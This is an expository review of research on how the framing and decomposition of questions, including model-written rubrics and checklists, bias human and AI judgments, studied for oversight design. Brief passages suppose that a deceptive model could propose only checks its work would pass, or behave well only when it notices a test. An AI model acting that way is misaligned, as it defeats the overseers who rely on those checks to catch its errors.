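They first asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics and for a search term they would use to learn more about each. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each term leaned in one direction. The share that did ranged from 9% (on crime rates) to 34% (on the economic effects of coronavirus). On every topic, the direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation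 was 0.34. Only 8% said they had written their search term to confirm what they believed.

Leung and Urminsky measured how one-sided search terms affect beliefs by randomly assigning people opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". In all, 1,658 people searched Google for their assigned term and then gave their opinion. The table shows how far apart the two groups' opinions were on each topic, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

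| Topic | Difference in beliefs (d) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 |
| Health effects of caffeine | 1.08 |
| Bitcoin's effect on society | 0.69 |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 |
| Economic effects of coronavirus | 0.50 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 |

The wording of the search term might have influenced people directly, as loaded wording does in surveys. To check, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same balanced results about caffeine but told some of them that the results came from a one-sided search. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the earlier gap came from the pages the search returned.

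ChatGPT, tested with GPT-3.5, produced a similar effect, even though its answers to one-sided queries mentioned the other side. The groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. One-sided searches also influenced what people did. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's health benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

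These experiments compare two opposite one-sided searches, and most people's own searches are less extreme. In the study closest to ordinary use, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Half used their own search term and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each additional point of belief before the search predicted 0.64 additional points afterwards among people who used their own terms, and 0.55 among those who used the balanced term. The direction of people's own terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. A single self-chosen search had a real but small effect, and beliefs mostly persisted for other reasons.

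A second search did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs. The gap between the benefits and risks groups fell from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale when people were asked, before they searched, how the opposite term might have changed their view. Changing the results was more promising. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that quietly mixed balanced results with those for the user's own term, and a chatbot told to cover several perspectives. Both changed people's beliefs, and users found the broader results just as useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky measured how far beliefs moved, but not whether they became more accurate.

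An AI search tool can also rewrite the question before searching. When Leung and Urminsky tried the AI-assisted version of Bing, it changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it did not broaden queries consistently, and one-sided searches about caffeine still influenced people's beliefs. A tool that rewrites queries acts as a decomposer, and users who see only its summary can't tell whether it broadened or narrowed their question.

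### When the model under review suggests the checks

An overseer who doesn't know a field well may not know what to check, and the model whose answer is in doubt is an obvious source of suggestions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each answer, then read the answer of a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave new probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave final ones.

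Half the participants also received six research questions for each answer, which the same model wrote to help people evaluate it. These participants got 73% of the answers right and the control group got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The model was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all its answers would have done about as well as either group and saved roughly 16 hours of research.

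In the first of the study's two waves, the group with the model's questions did significantly worse than the control group, but in the second there was no significant difference. Across both waves, the two groups gained equal confidence in the model's wrong answers, but the group with the model's questions gained less confidence in the model's right answers.

In both groups, people became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing their own research. Someone who weighed representative evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." But a layperson with 20 minutes to research a point of evidence law will probably find no contradiction whether the model is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio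 of finding none is therefore close to 1, yet these participants treated it as support for the model's answer.

Poor suggestions from the model were probably part of the problem. Recchia and colleagues showed experts the 12 questions that the model had answered incorrectly, along with its suggested research questions. For each of the 12, the experts thought at least one suggestion would help a layperson find the right answer. But on average they judged only 39% of the suggestions useful, and 55% of those the model had marked as high priority, so a participant could work through most of the list without finding any sign of the error.

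This is weak evidence against letting a model propose the checks on its own work. The control group received no research questions, so the experiment can't show whether questions from an expert or a different model would have worked better. The model had no known incentive to steer people away from its mistakes, and may simply not have detected them. Newer models might write better questions, but their errors might also be harder to find, and a deceptive model could suggest only checks that its work would pass. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods and two-option questions.

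Showing people the case for both answers worked better. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time. Those who first read its arguments for each of the two answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. According to the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the paired arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. The model still wrote everything people read, but it had to include the case against its own answer.

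## What the list of subquestions leaves out

A missing subquestion is harder for a reviewer to object to than a loaded word or a one-sided set of questions, because it isn't on the page. In the release assessment, all three answers in split A are correct. Nobody was assigned the question about test awareness, so no answerer made a mistake by leaving it out.

To notice a missing subquestion, a reviewer needs something to compare the list with, such as a second list or their own knowledge of the subject. Even then, people often miss omissions, as judges did in one of Ought's experiments. The classic measurements of this problem come from the 1970s and use fault trees, which are diagrams engineers draw to work out how a system might fail.

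### Fault trees

A fault tree has a failure at the top and branches down into the events that could cause it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces one for a salt mine that stores radioactive waste, where the failure is the release of waste into the environment. A large meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcano could cause it directly. Groundwater could also carry the waste out, and a lower row shows what might lead to that, including accidental drilling and a badly sealed mine shaft.

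If any one cause is enough to produce the failure, and the causes are independent with probabilities p1 to pn, then:

```
P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)
           ≈ p1 + p2 + ... + pn     when every p is small
```

Each branch adds to the total, so leaving one out can only make the system look safer. Likewise, if release requires a pass on every subquestion, removing one can change the decision from "do not release" to "release", but never the reverse.

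A missing branch can also add more risk than all the listed branches combined. Suppose the listed causes give a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident each year, and there is a 1% chance that the engineers overlooked a cause with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one each year. The possible overlooked cause adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the calculated risk. John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power whom Slovic and colleagues quote, made a similar objection to reactor safety studies in 1976. He thought serious errors in the analysis were likely enough "to render meaningless the tiny computed probability of accident".

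Some of the dangers that experts have overlooked came from connections between parts of a system. According to Slovic and colleagues, the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables were not kept apart. Five inspectors who each checked one cooling system could have passed all five. Decomposition probably makes such dangers easier to miss, because they don't belong to any one part.

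### A car that fails to start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice missing branches. It used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, and listed specific causes such as lights left on. The seventh was "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

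Of the lay participants, 93 saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". If the group without those three branches had kept the missing causes in mind, they should have counted them under "all other problems" and given that category 46.8%, but they gave it 14%.

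| Saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people forgot the missing branches | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 lay people | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 lay people | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

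The fourth column shows what people would answer if they forgot the missing branches completely and scaled up the remaining shares in proportion until they added up to 100%. For the first group, that gives 7.8 / (100 − 39), or 12.8%. By the same calculation, this group would blame the battery for 43% of failures. They did, so they answered almost exactly as if the missing causes didn't exist.

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics gave "all other problems" over twice the share they would have given it if they had completely forgotten the missing branches. Still, more than half of the missing share went to the branches they could see. The groups were also small, and only 13 mechanics saw the full tree. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence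 in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust completely.

Nobody checked what actually stops cars from starting. The "should have been" figures come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, who may have been wrong. So the experiment measures the effect of decomposition but can't show which tree led to better estimates.

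A second study repeated the result and, more worryingly, found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failure *from all causes* to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A safety assessment with a short list of dangers could make the total danger look smaller in the same way.

The amount of detail mattered much less. When a branch appeared as a bare heading, people could still estimate fairly accurately how troublesome it would look with its causes listed. So a decomposer without time to investigate a danger can still help by naming it. But people assigned about 30% more of the blame to the same problems when the researchers presented them as two branches instead of one. Support theory, a later account of probability judgment, helps explain this pattern.

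### Why "all other problems" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition system" may remind them of a faulty coil, while "all other problems" doesn't remind them of anything in particular.
- Ambiguity: some causes fit under several headings. Once the starting branch has gone, a participant who thinks of a bad connection may count it under the battery.
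- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, so anything left over must be rare.

Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the fault tree's cover story was. They separately observed which causes participants came up with and how participants sorted causes into categories. The results supported availability as an explanation for the underestimation, which was worse when a cause or category was ambiguous. Participants had definite expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

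Asking people to think of causes missing from the list before they estimate can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who generated more reasons for failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. The longer task felt harder, and they seem to have concluded from this that such problems are uncommon. People who knew less about the subject relied on this feeling of difficulty, while people who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Asking what else could go wrong therefore probably works better with experts than with laypeople.

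*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) offers a different explanation, that people start by giving every listed event an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Even leading experts in decision analysis did this, although the bias shrank with knowledge of the subject. On this account, "all other problems" starts at one seventh on the full tree and one quarter on a pruned one, regardless of how much it covers.

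The car experiment allows a rough check. Suppose people average the equal share with their real belief, giving the equal share a weight w between 0 and 1. On the full tree, the three branches that will disappear and "all other problems" get four of the seven equal shares. On the pruned tree, "all other problems" has to cover the same causes with one of four. The beliefs cancel, which leaves:

```
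shortfall = w × (4/7 − 1/4) = w × 32 percentage points
```

The shortfalls among lay people were 33 and 38 points, so even the maximum weight of 1 doesn't quite account for them. A weight of 1 would also mean that people gave every branch the same share, but the first group gave the battery 43% and the engine 12%. Equal starting shares, at least in this simple form, can't fully explain the shortfalls. Fox and Clemen argue that availability and ambiguity can't fully explain their own results either, so there are probably several causes.

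### When it makes sense to trust a list

Credibility didn't explain the experiments' results, but relying on someone else's list is often sensible. If an experienced mechanic leaves a cause off a list of common faults, a driver has some reason to think that cause is rare.

An issue's absence from the list is stronger evidence that it is unimportant if the author would usually have listed it had it mattered. For example, a reader might think there is an even chance that an issue is important, then find that the list doesn't mention it. If the author is a careful expert who lists 90% of important issues and 20% of unimportant ones, the odds that the issue is important fall to 0.1/0.8, a probability of 11%. If the author lists only half of the important issues and the same 20% of unimportant ones, the odds are 0.5/0.8, a probability of 38%.

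This reasoning also assumes that the author tried to make the list complete and that nobody has shortened it since. The reasoning didn't really apply to the people with pruned trees, who had been told in the instructions to expect gaps.

Answerers in factored cognition usually know less about the main question than the decomposer does, so each has good reason to trust the list of subquestions. But if they all trust it, their willingness to answer the subquestions doesn't show that the list is complete.

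### Removing one subquestion

Suppose the decomposer removes one subquestion from split B, the one that produced the 8% rate of harmful action. The remaining answers are a pass on skills, a pass on safeguards and the finding that the model showed signs of noticing the test in 700 runs.

The developer still needs a rate to compare with the 5% limit, and the obvious choice is the overall rate of 3.1%, so the verdict changes to "release". A reviewer who felt uneasy about the 700 runs would have to raise the estimate by at least 1.9 percentage points to change that verdict, without any finding that justifies the increase.

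The shortened split B is arguably more misleading than split A. Both end in "release", but the shortened list includes a question about test awareness, so a reader may assume that somebody has dealt with it.

### How much model-written lists miss

Developers increasingly ask language models to write the list of subquestions. A common case is a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a response, which replaces "Which of these two responses is better?" with several yes/no subquestions about each one.

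*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured what such lists miss in 1,147 comparisons between two responses. For each comparison, two annotators independently wrote criteria from the user's instruction, without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most final lists had four to six criteria. Lists from five methods that use a language model included between 26% and 54% of the human criteria.

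Longer lists didn't solve the problem. One method averaged 13 criteria per list and still missed 60% of the human ones. The method with the best coverage started from general criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing on the human lists. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinated, although a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it.

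They also had models judge the responses using different lists. The table shows how often five of the seven judges agreed with the human preference. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No list | List written by the judge | List written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
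| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The judge and the responses are the same in each row, so the difference between the last two columns comes almost entirely from the decomposition. The difference was 22 to 28 points for all seven judges, and the stronger judges gained about as much from the human list as the weaker ones. On the safety comparisons, methods with model-written lists chose the better response 25–39% of the time, compared with 89–95% for methods with human lists. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models left out criteria about when to refuse.

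Generating more lists didn't supply what was missing, probably because samples from one model share the same gaps. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four of its own lists and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 57% however many lists it generated, but 75% with two human criteria per comparison.

In two cases, the model's list of subquestions left out whether the task could be done as stated. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written list checked whether the response pointed out the missing rate. The model's list checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that made up a rate of 3% and calculated correctly. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The model's list made "all cases" a requirement, so it penalised the response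 that admitted the limits.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult comparisons, including many where the worse response was longer or better formatted. People supplied both the human lists of criteria and the correct preferences, which may have given those lists an advantage. The model-written lists also contained irrelevant criteria, so omissions can't explain the whole difference in accuracy.

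Still, a poor list can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a test in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark from 55.6% with holistic judgment to 42.9%.

Models do much better when the parts are already in the text. In *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025), two models split claims from Wikipedia into questions, which covered 87% and 89% of the smaller claims within them. The models had access to the evidence while writing the questions, and another model judged the coverage, so the true figures may be lower. Even at 89% coverage, a claim with four parts would have at least one uncovered part 37% of the time, if the misses are independent.

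A release decision is more like the savings question than a Wikipedia claim, because the question "Is this model safe to release?" doesn't mention test awareness. Medical questions seem to pose the same difficulty. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models given no examples captured some of the general intent of human-written rubrics but not their detailed, clinically grounded criteria.

The length of a list of subquestions is a poor guide to whether it is complete. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), researchers told a model to split questions into at most five search queries. It wrote exactly five for 93% of the questions in one dataset and 99% in another, even though most questions needed only two or three facts. The number of queries had almost no correlation with the number of facts needed. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*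 (2025) found missed requirements or similar gaps in the reasoning for 44.5% of programming tasks. Adding steps helped reliably only when they dealt with the requirements the model had missed.

Some research on decomposition can't detect omissions because the researchers have already removed them. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, checked every split by hand to ensure that correct subanswers would give the correct final answer. That suited their aim of studying how models carry out a sound plan, but it means their accuracy figures don't measure what happens when a model has to write the list itself.

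Gaps matter more when a developer uses the list for training, because a model can earn a high score while failing on whatever the list omits. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a missing criterion lets a factual error through. *Rubricon* (2026) uses the same weakness to find gaps. A model writes responses meant to satisfy every criterion on the current list, a separate check looks for remaining defects, and each defect becomes a new criterion. For the release decision, a reviewer could describe an unsafe model that would pass every question in split A, such as one that behaves well only when it notices a test.

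## How finely each part is divided

A list of subquestions can cover everything and still favour one conclusion, because the decomposer also decides how many subquestions each part gets. In the release assessment, "Could someone use the model for a serious cyberattack?" might be a single subquestion. A more worried decomposer might ask separately about attacks on hospitals, banks, power grids and any other target. Both lists cover the same danger, but the second will probably make it look bigger.

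Dividing a part more finely can give it more weight in the answer for two reasons. First, people tend to give a part more probability or importance when they see it in pieces, as Fischhoff and colleagues found when they presented the same car problems as two branches instead of one. Second, if the recombination rule counts every item equally, a part with four items counts four times as much as a part with one, even when every answer is correct.

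### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from homicide" covers the same deaths as "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", but people rate the longer description as more likely. Replacing a general description with its specific cases is called unpacking.

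In the theory, each description A has a level of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

```
P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))
```

If A1 and A2 are separate cases that together make up A, then:

```
s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)
```

The first inequality means that listing the cases within one question can raise the support for A. The second means that asking about each case separately can raise it further. The original theory had an equals sign where the second inequality is now, and Rottenstreich and Tversky replaced it in 1997.

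As an example with invented numbers, suppose an answerer assigns support of 8 to "the model will cause no serious incident this year" and 2 to "it will cause one". Listing two kinds of incident raises the support for an incident to 3, and asking about each kind separately gives 2 for each, or 4 in total.

```
one description:          2 / (2 + 8)        = 20%
both kinds listed:        3 / (3 + 8)        = 27%
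each kind judged alone:   (2 + 2) / (4 + 8)  = 33%
```

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give two reasons why support might rise. A list can remind people of cases they had neglected, and it can make cases they had already considered more prominent.

Unpacking the alternative, B, makes A look less likely. Language models may do something similar. Those in Parikh's test agreed less often that Luna was the better name for a cat when the prompt also mentioned Willow, though they did not have to estimate a probability.

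### Doctors with short and long lists

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested support theory on doctors. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. A random half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list plus appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

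| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | about 19% | about 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

The figures for ectopic pregnancy are 100% minus the other two. "Everything else" includes the three extra diagnoses whether or not they were listed, so it should have had the same probability in both groups. Any doctor knows that appendicitis causes pain in that part of the abdomen, so the doctors can't have learned anything new about the patient from the long list.

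The next experiment was closer to factored cognition, because each person answered only one subquestion. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
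| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

An overseer with all four answers would notice that they add up to more than 100%, but one who had asked only about survival beyond ten years would have an estimate of 69% and no obvious reason to doubt it.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply overestimate whatever a question asks about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. The researchers conclude that people overestimate an outcome when the question names it and leaves several alternatives unnamed. The results fit that conclusion, although comparing students with experts is not ideal.

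Unpacking also affected a treatment decision. Another 148 students read one of two descriptions of a woman with lupus who had a fever, a headache and tenderness over her sinuses. The short version said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The long version also listed four more serious conditions, among them bleeding around the brain. Among students who read the short version, 20% thought a brain scan was worthwhile, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

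The students may have reasonably taken the longer list as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that hints explain their results in general. The heart attack experts, for instance, knew that other physicians were judging other outcomes, so they could infer little from the question. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the brain scans, where a student could reasonably wonder why the case mentioned bleeding.

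Giving answerers more evidence can make the problem worse. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment in which people judged the guilt of five murder suspects, only one of whom could be guilty. The probabilities for the five added up to more when the case file implicated all of them more strongly. The proposed explanation is that people who are judging suspect A discount the other four by a weight w, which is below 1:

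```
s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D) + s(E))
w        = 1 − β × s(A)
```

β is positive, so the stronger the case against A, the less attention the alternatives get. If all five suspects have equal support, each one's judged probability is 1 / (1 + 4w), and the total is 5 / (1 + 4w). With w at 0.75, the total is 125%. Doubling the evidence against everyone lowers w to 0.5 and raises the total to 167%, although no suspect has become more suspicious relative to the others. Answerers who each judge one danger from a lot of alarming evidence might overestimate in the same way.

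### When unpacking lowers the estimate

A longer description of an event does not always make it seem more likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, was to hate some types of pets. Some students were instead asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others about "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions mean the same thing, but tarantulas are a typical pet for a child to hate and horses are not.

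| Description | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| General description only | 56.2% |
| Typical case listed | 57.3% |
| Untypical case listed | 44.6% |
| General description, after memorising typical cases | 55.1% |
| General description, after memorising untypical cases | 55.0% |

Listing a typical case made no significant difference, and listing an atypical one lowered the estimate by almost 12 points. The last two rows come from students who had first studied a list of words that included the case, supposedly for a memory test. Having horses in mind did not change their estimates, so the case had to be part of the question to affect them.

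Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing untypical cases can lower an estimate. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". They suggest that people usually judge a general description by its typical cases, and that listed cases partly replace those instead of adding to them. An untypical case lowers the estimate if there is less evidence for it than for the cases it replaces, and raises it if there is more. A decomposer who asks whether a model will cause an accident "by misreading a tide table or in some other way" might therefore get a lower estimate than one who asks about accidents in general.

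The variety of the examples also affects estimates. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked people how likely an Italian businessman was to visit a European city in the next month. They gave some people Warsaw, Budapest and Prague as examples, and others Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Across 12 questions of this kind, varied examples led to higher estimates overall than similar ones, possibly because they brought more of the category to mind. In a pilot study with 86 people, the average estimate without examples fell between the two.

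These results are a serious problem for the first inequality in support theory. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski report that even its proponents, Rottenstreich and Tversky, predicted the effect in three cases and observed it in two. But in the experiments with pets and diseases, people gave a single probability for the whole description. The Stanford doctors gave each diagnosis its own probability, so their task involved the second inequality as well. Decomposition normally works like the doctors' task, because each subquestion gets its own answer. Adding up separate estimates therefore seems more likely to exaggerate the probability of a danger than listing examples of it in one question, though this may not hold when every case has little support.

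### The pull towards equal shares

If you ask people how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, they may think of two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. If you ask how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, they may think of seven, one for each day. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich found that the first wording pulled estimates towards 1/2 and the second pulled them towards 1/7. This effect is called partition dependence, where a partition is a way of dividing all the possibilities so that they don't overlap.

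The rough check on the car experiment averaged the equal share with the person's real belief. In general form, that gives:

```
judged probability = λ/n + (1 − λ)p
```

Here n is the number of branches, p is the probability the person would give without the bias, and λ is the weight on the equal share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this type. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) also uses one, and adds a pull towards the person's answers to previous questions.

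Suppose λ is 0.3 and p is 0.1. As one of two branches, the event gets 0.15 + 0.07, or 22%. As one of five, it gets 0.06 + 0.07, or 13%. If the decomposer splits the event itself into k of the n branches, its total becomes λk/n + (1 − λ)p, so an event that takes up four of five branches gets 0.24 + 0.07, or 31%. The two five-branch lists look equally thorough, but the second makes the event seem more than twice as likely as the first.

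Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments with 603 Americans. In one experiment, people read part of a recommendation letter for K.T., one of 100 applicants to a company that would offer jobs to 10 of them. The table gives the average estimates under the two wordings and the value of λ that would account for the gap between them, calculated by dividing that gap by the gap between the equal shares.

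| Event | Equal shares suggested | Average estimates | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% or 47.5% | 0.31 |
| The warmest day next week is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% or 66.9% | 0.47 |
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 50% or 14% | 31.9% or 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% or 14% | 27.7% or 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 companies | 50% or 3% | 19.8% or 18.0% | 0.04 |

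The weekday question is a useful check because its wording with more branches suggests a *higher* share (five days out of seven), and estimates rose as predicted. The effects were mostly smaller than in the original experiments. The difference for IBM could easily be chance, and the lacrosse result was significant in only one of two tests. Ding and Feldman also offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose the most. In the original experiment, 23% took the bet with the two-way wording and 11% with the other. The replication did not reproduce this effect, as 21% and 24% took the bet.

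These values of λ may be too low, since the wording did not always change how people divided up the possibilities. A third of those who saw the two-way wording about Sunday still answered close to 1/7. An answerer who gets a printed list of branches from a decomposer has less freedom to divide the possibilities differently.

The formula also doesn't explain why the Stanford doctors lowered their estimate for gastroenteritis more than their estimate for ectopic pregnancy. Both diagnoses went from one option in three to one in six, so a single λ implies equal losses, but gastroenteritis lost 15 points and ectopic pregnancy about four. Perhaps seeing appendicitis on the list gave the doctors a particular reason to doubt gastroenteritis.

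Fox and Clemen found the same pull when people divided a continuous quantity into ranges, as they report in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. Imagine that the developer asks an expert to predict the model's rate of harmful action in ordinary use, where anything above 5% rules out release. The expert really thinks there is a 40% chance that the rate exceeds the limit. The developer could offer either of these sets of ranges:

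| Ranges offered | Ranges above the limit | Judged chance of exceeding it, if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1%, 1–3%, 3–5%, over 5% | 1 of 4 | 35.5% |
| 0–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, over 20% | 3 of 4 | 50.5% |

The second set makes the model seem more likely to fail than not. This bias can distort an answerer's count of harmful actions in test logs much less than a prediction of what the model will do next year.

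### Weights in a value tree

Some subquestions ask how much something matters. Decision analysts handle these with a value tree, which divides a goal into objectives and then into narrower sub-objectives. For the transit system, the objectives might be usefulness, cost and risk, with construction and maintenance under cost. In the usual version, which Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, sets out, each option gets a score v between 0 and 1 on every item at the bottom of the tree, and the weights w add up to 1:

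```
overall value = w1v1 + w2v2 + ... + wnvn
```

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, divided into between three and six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were divided in more detail. This effect, known as the splitting bias, appeared with several weighting methods, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from holistic judgments of whole options.

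The experiment shows that the weights depend on the tree, so when two trees give different weights, at least one set doesn't match what the person wants. "Bias" may still be too strong a word for any single set, because nobody has true weights to compare it with. Spelling out maintenance, for example, might help someone realise how much it matters.

One explanation is that people don't adjust weights enough for the difference between the best and worst options on each item, which the weights should reflect. If the transit designs differ by €500 million in total cost, they differ by less on construction alone, so construction should get less weight than cost did. People tend to reduce the weight too little, so the weights on the parts of cost add up to more than the original weight on cost.

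Pöyhönen and colleagues suggest a different explanation in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*: the numbers people give mostly reflect the order of importance, and only partly how much more important one thing is than another. This would explain their finding that dividing an item can either raise or lower its weight. As a simplified example, suppose someone gives one point to the least important item, two to the next and so on. With just cost and usefulness, and cost ranked first, cost gets two of the three points, or 67%. Splitting cost in two could have any of these results:

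| New ranking, most important first | Total weight of cost |
|---|---|
| construction, maintenance, usefulness | 5 of 6 points, or 83% |
| construction, usefulness, maintenance | 4 of 6 points, or 67% |
| usefulness, construction, maintenance | 3 of 6 points, or 50% |

Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen object that researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from the averages of large groups. If one person weights cost and usefulness 90 to 10 and another 10 to 90, the average is 50 to 50, although neither thinks the two are equally important. Averaging pulls weights towards equality in this way, and when items are weighted equally, a part with more items automatically gets more weight.

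That objection doesn't explain the results of Hämäläinen and Alaja's *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (2008), which studied individuals in a real dispute over regulating a lake and river system. Nearly all the local residents, whose preferences the analysis was supposed to capture, gave a group of items more total weight the more items it contained. Most of the university students avoided this bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja were testing whether instruction and training would help, and they conclude that the bias "remains a real threat".

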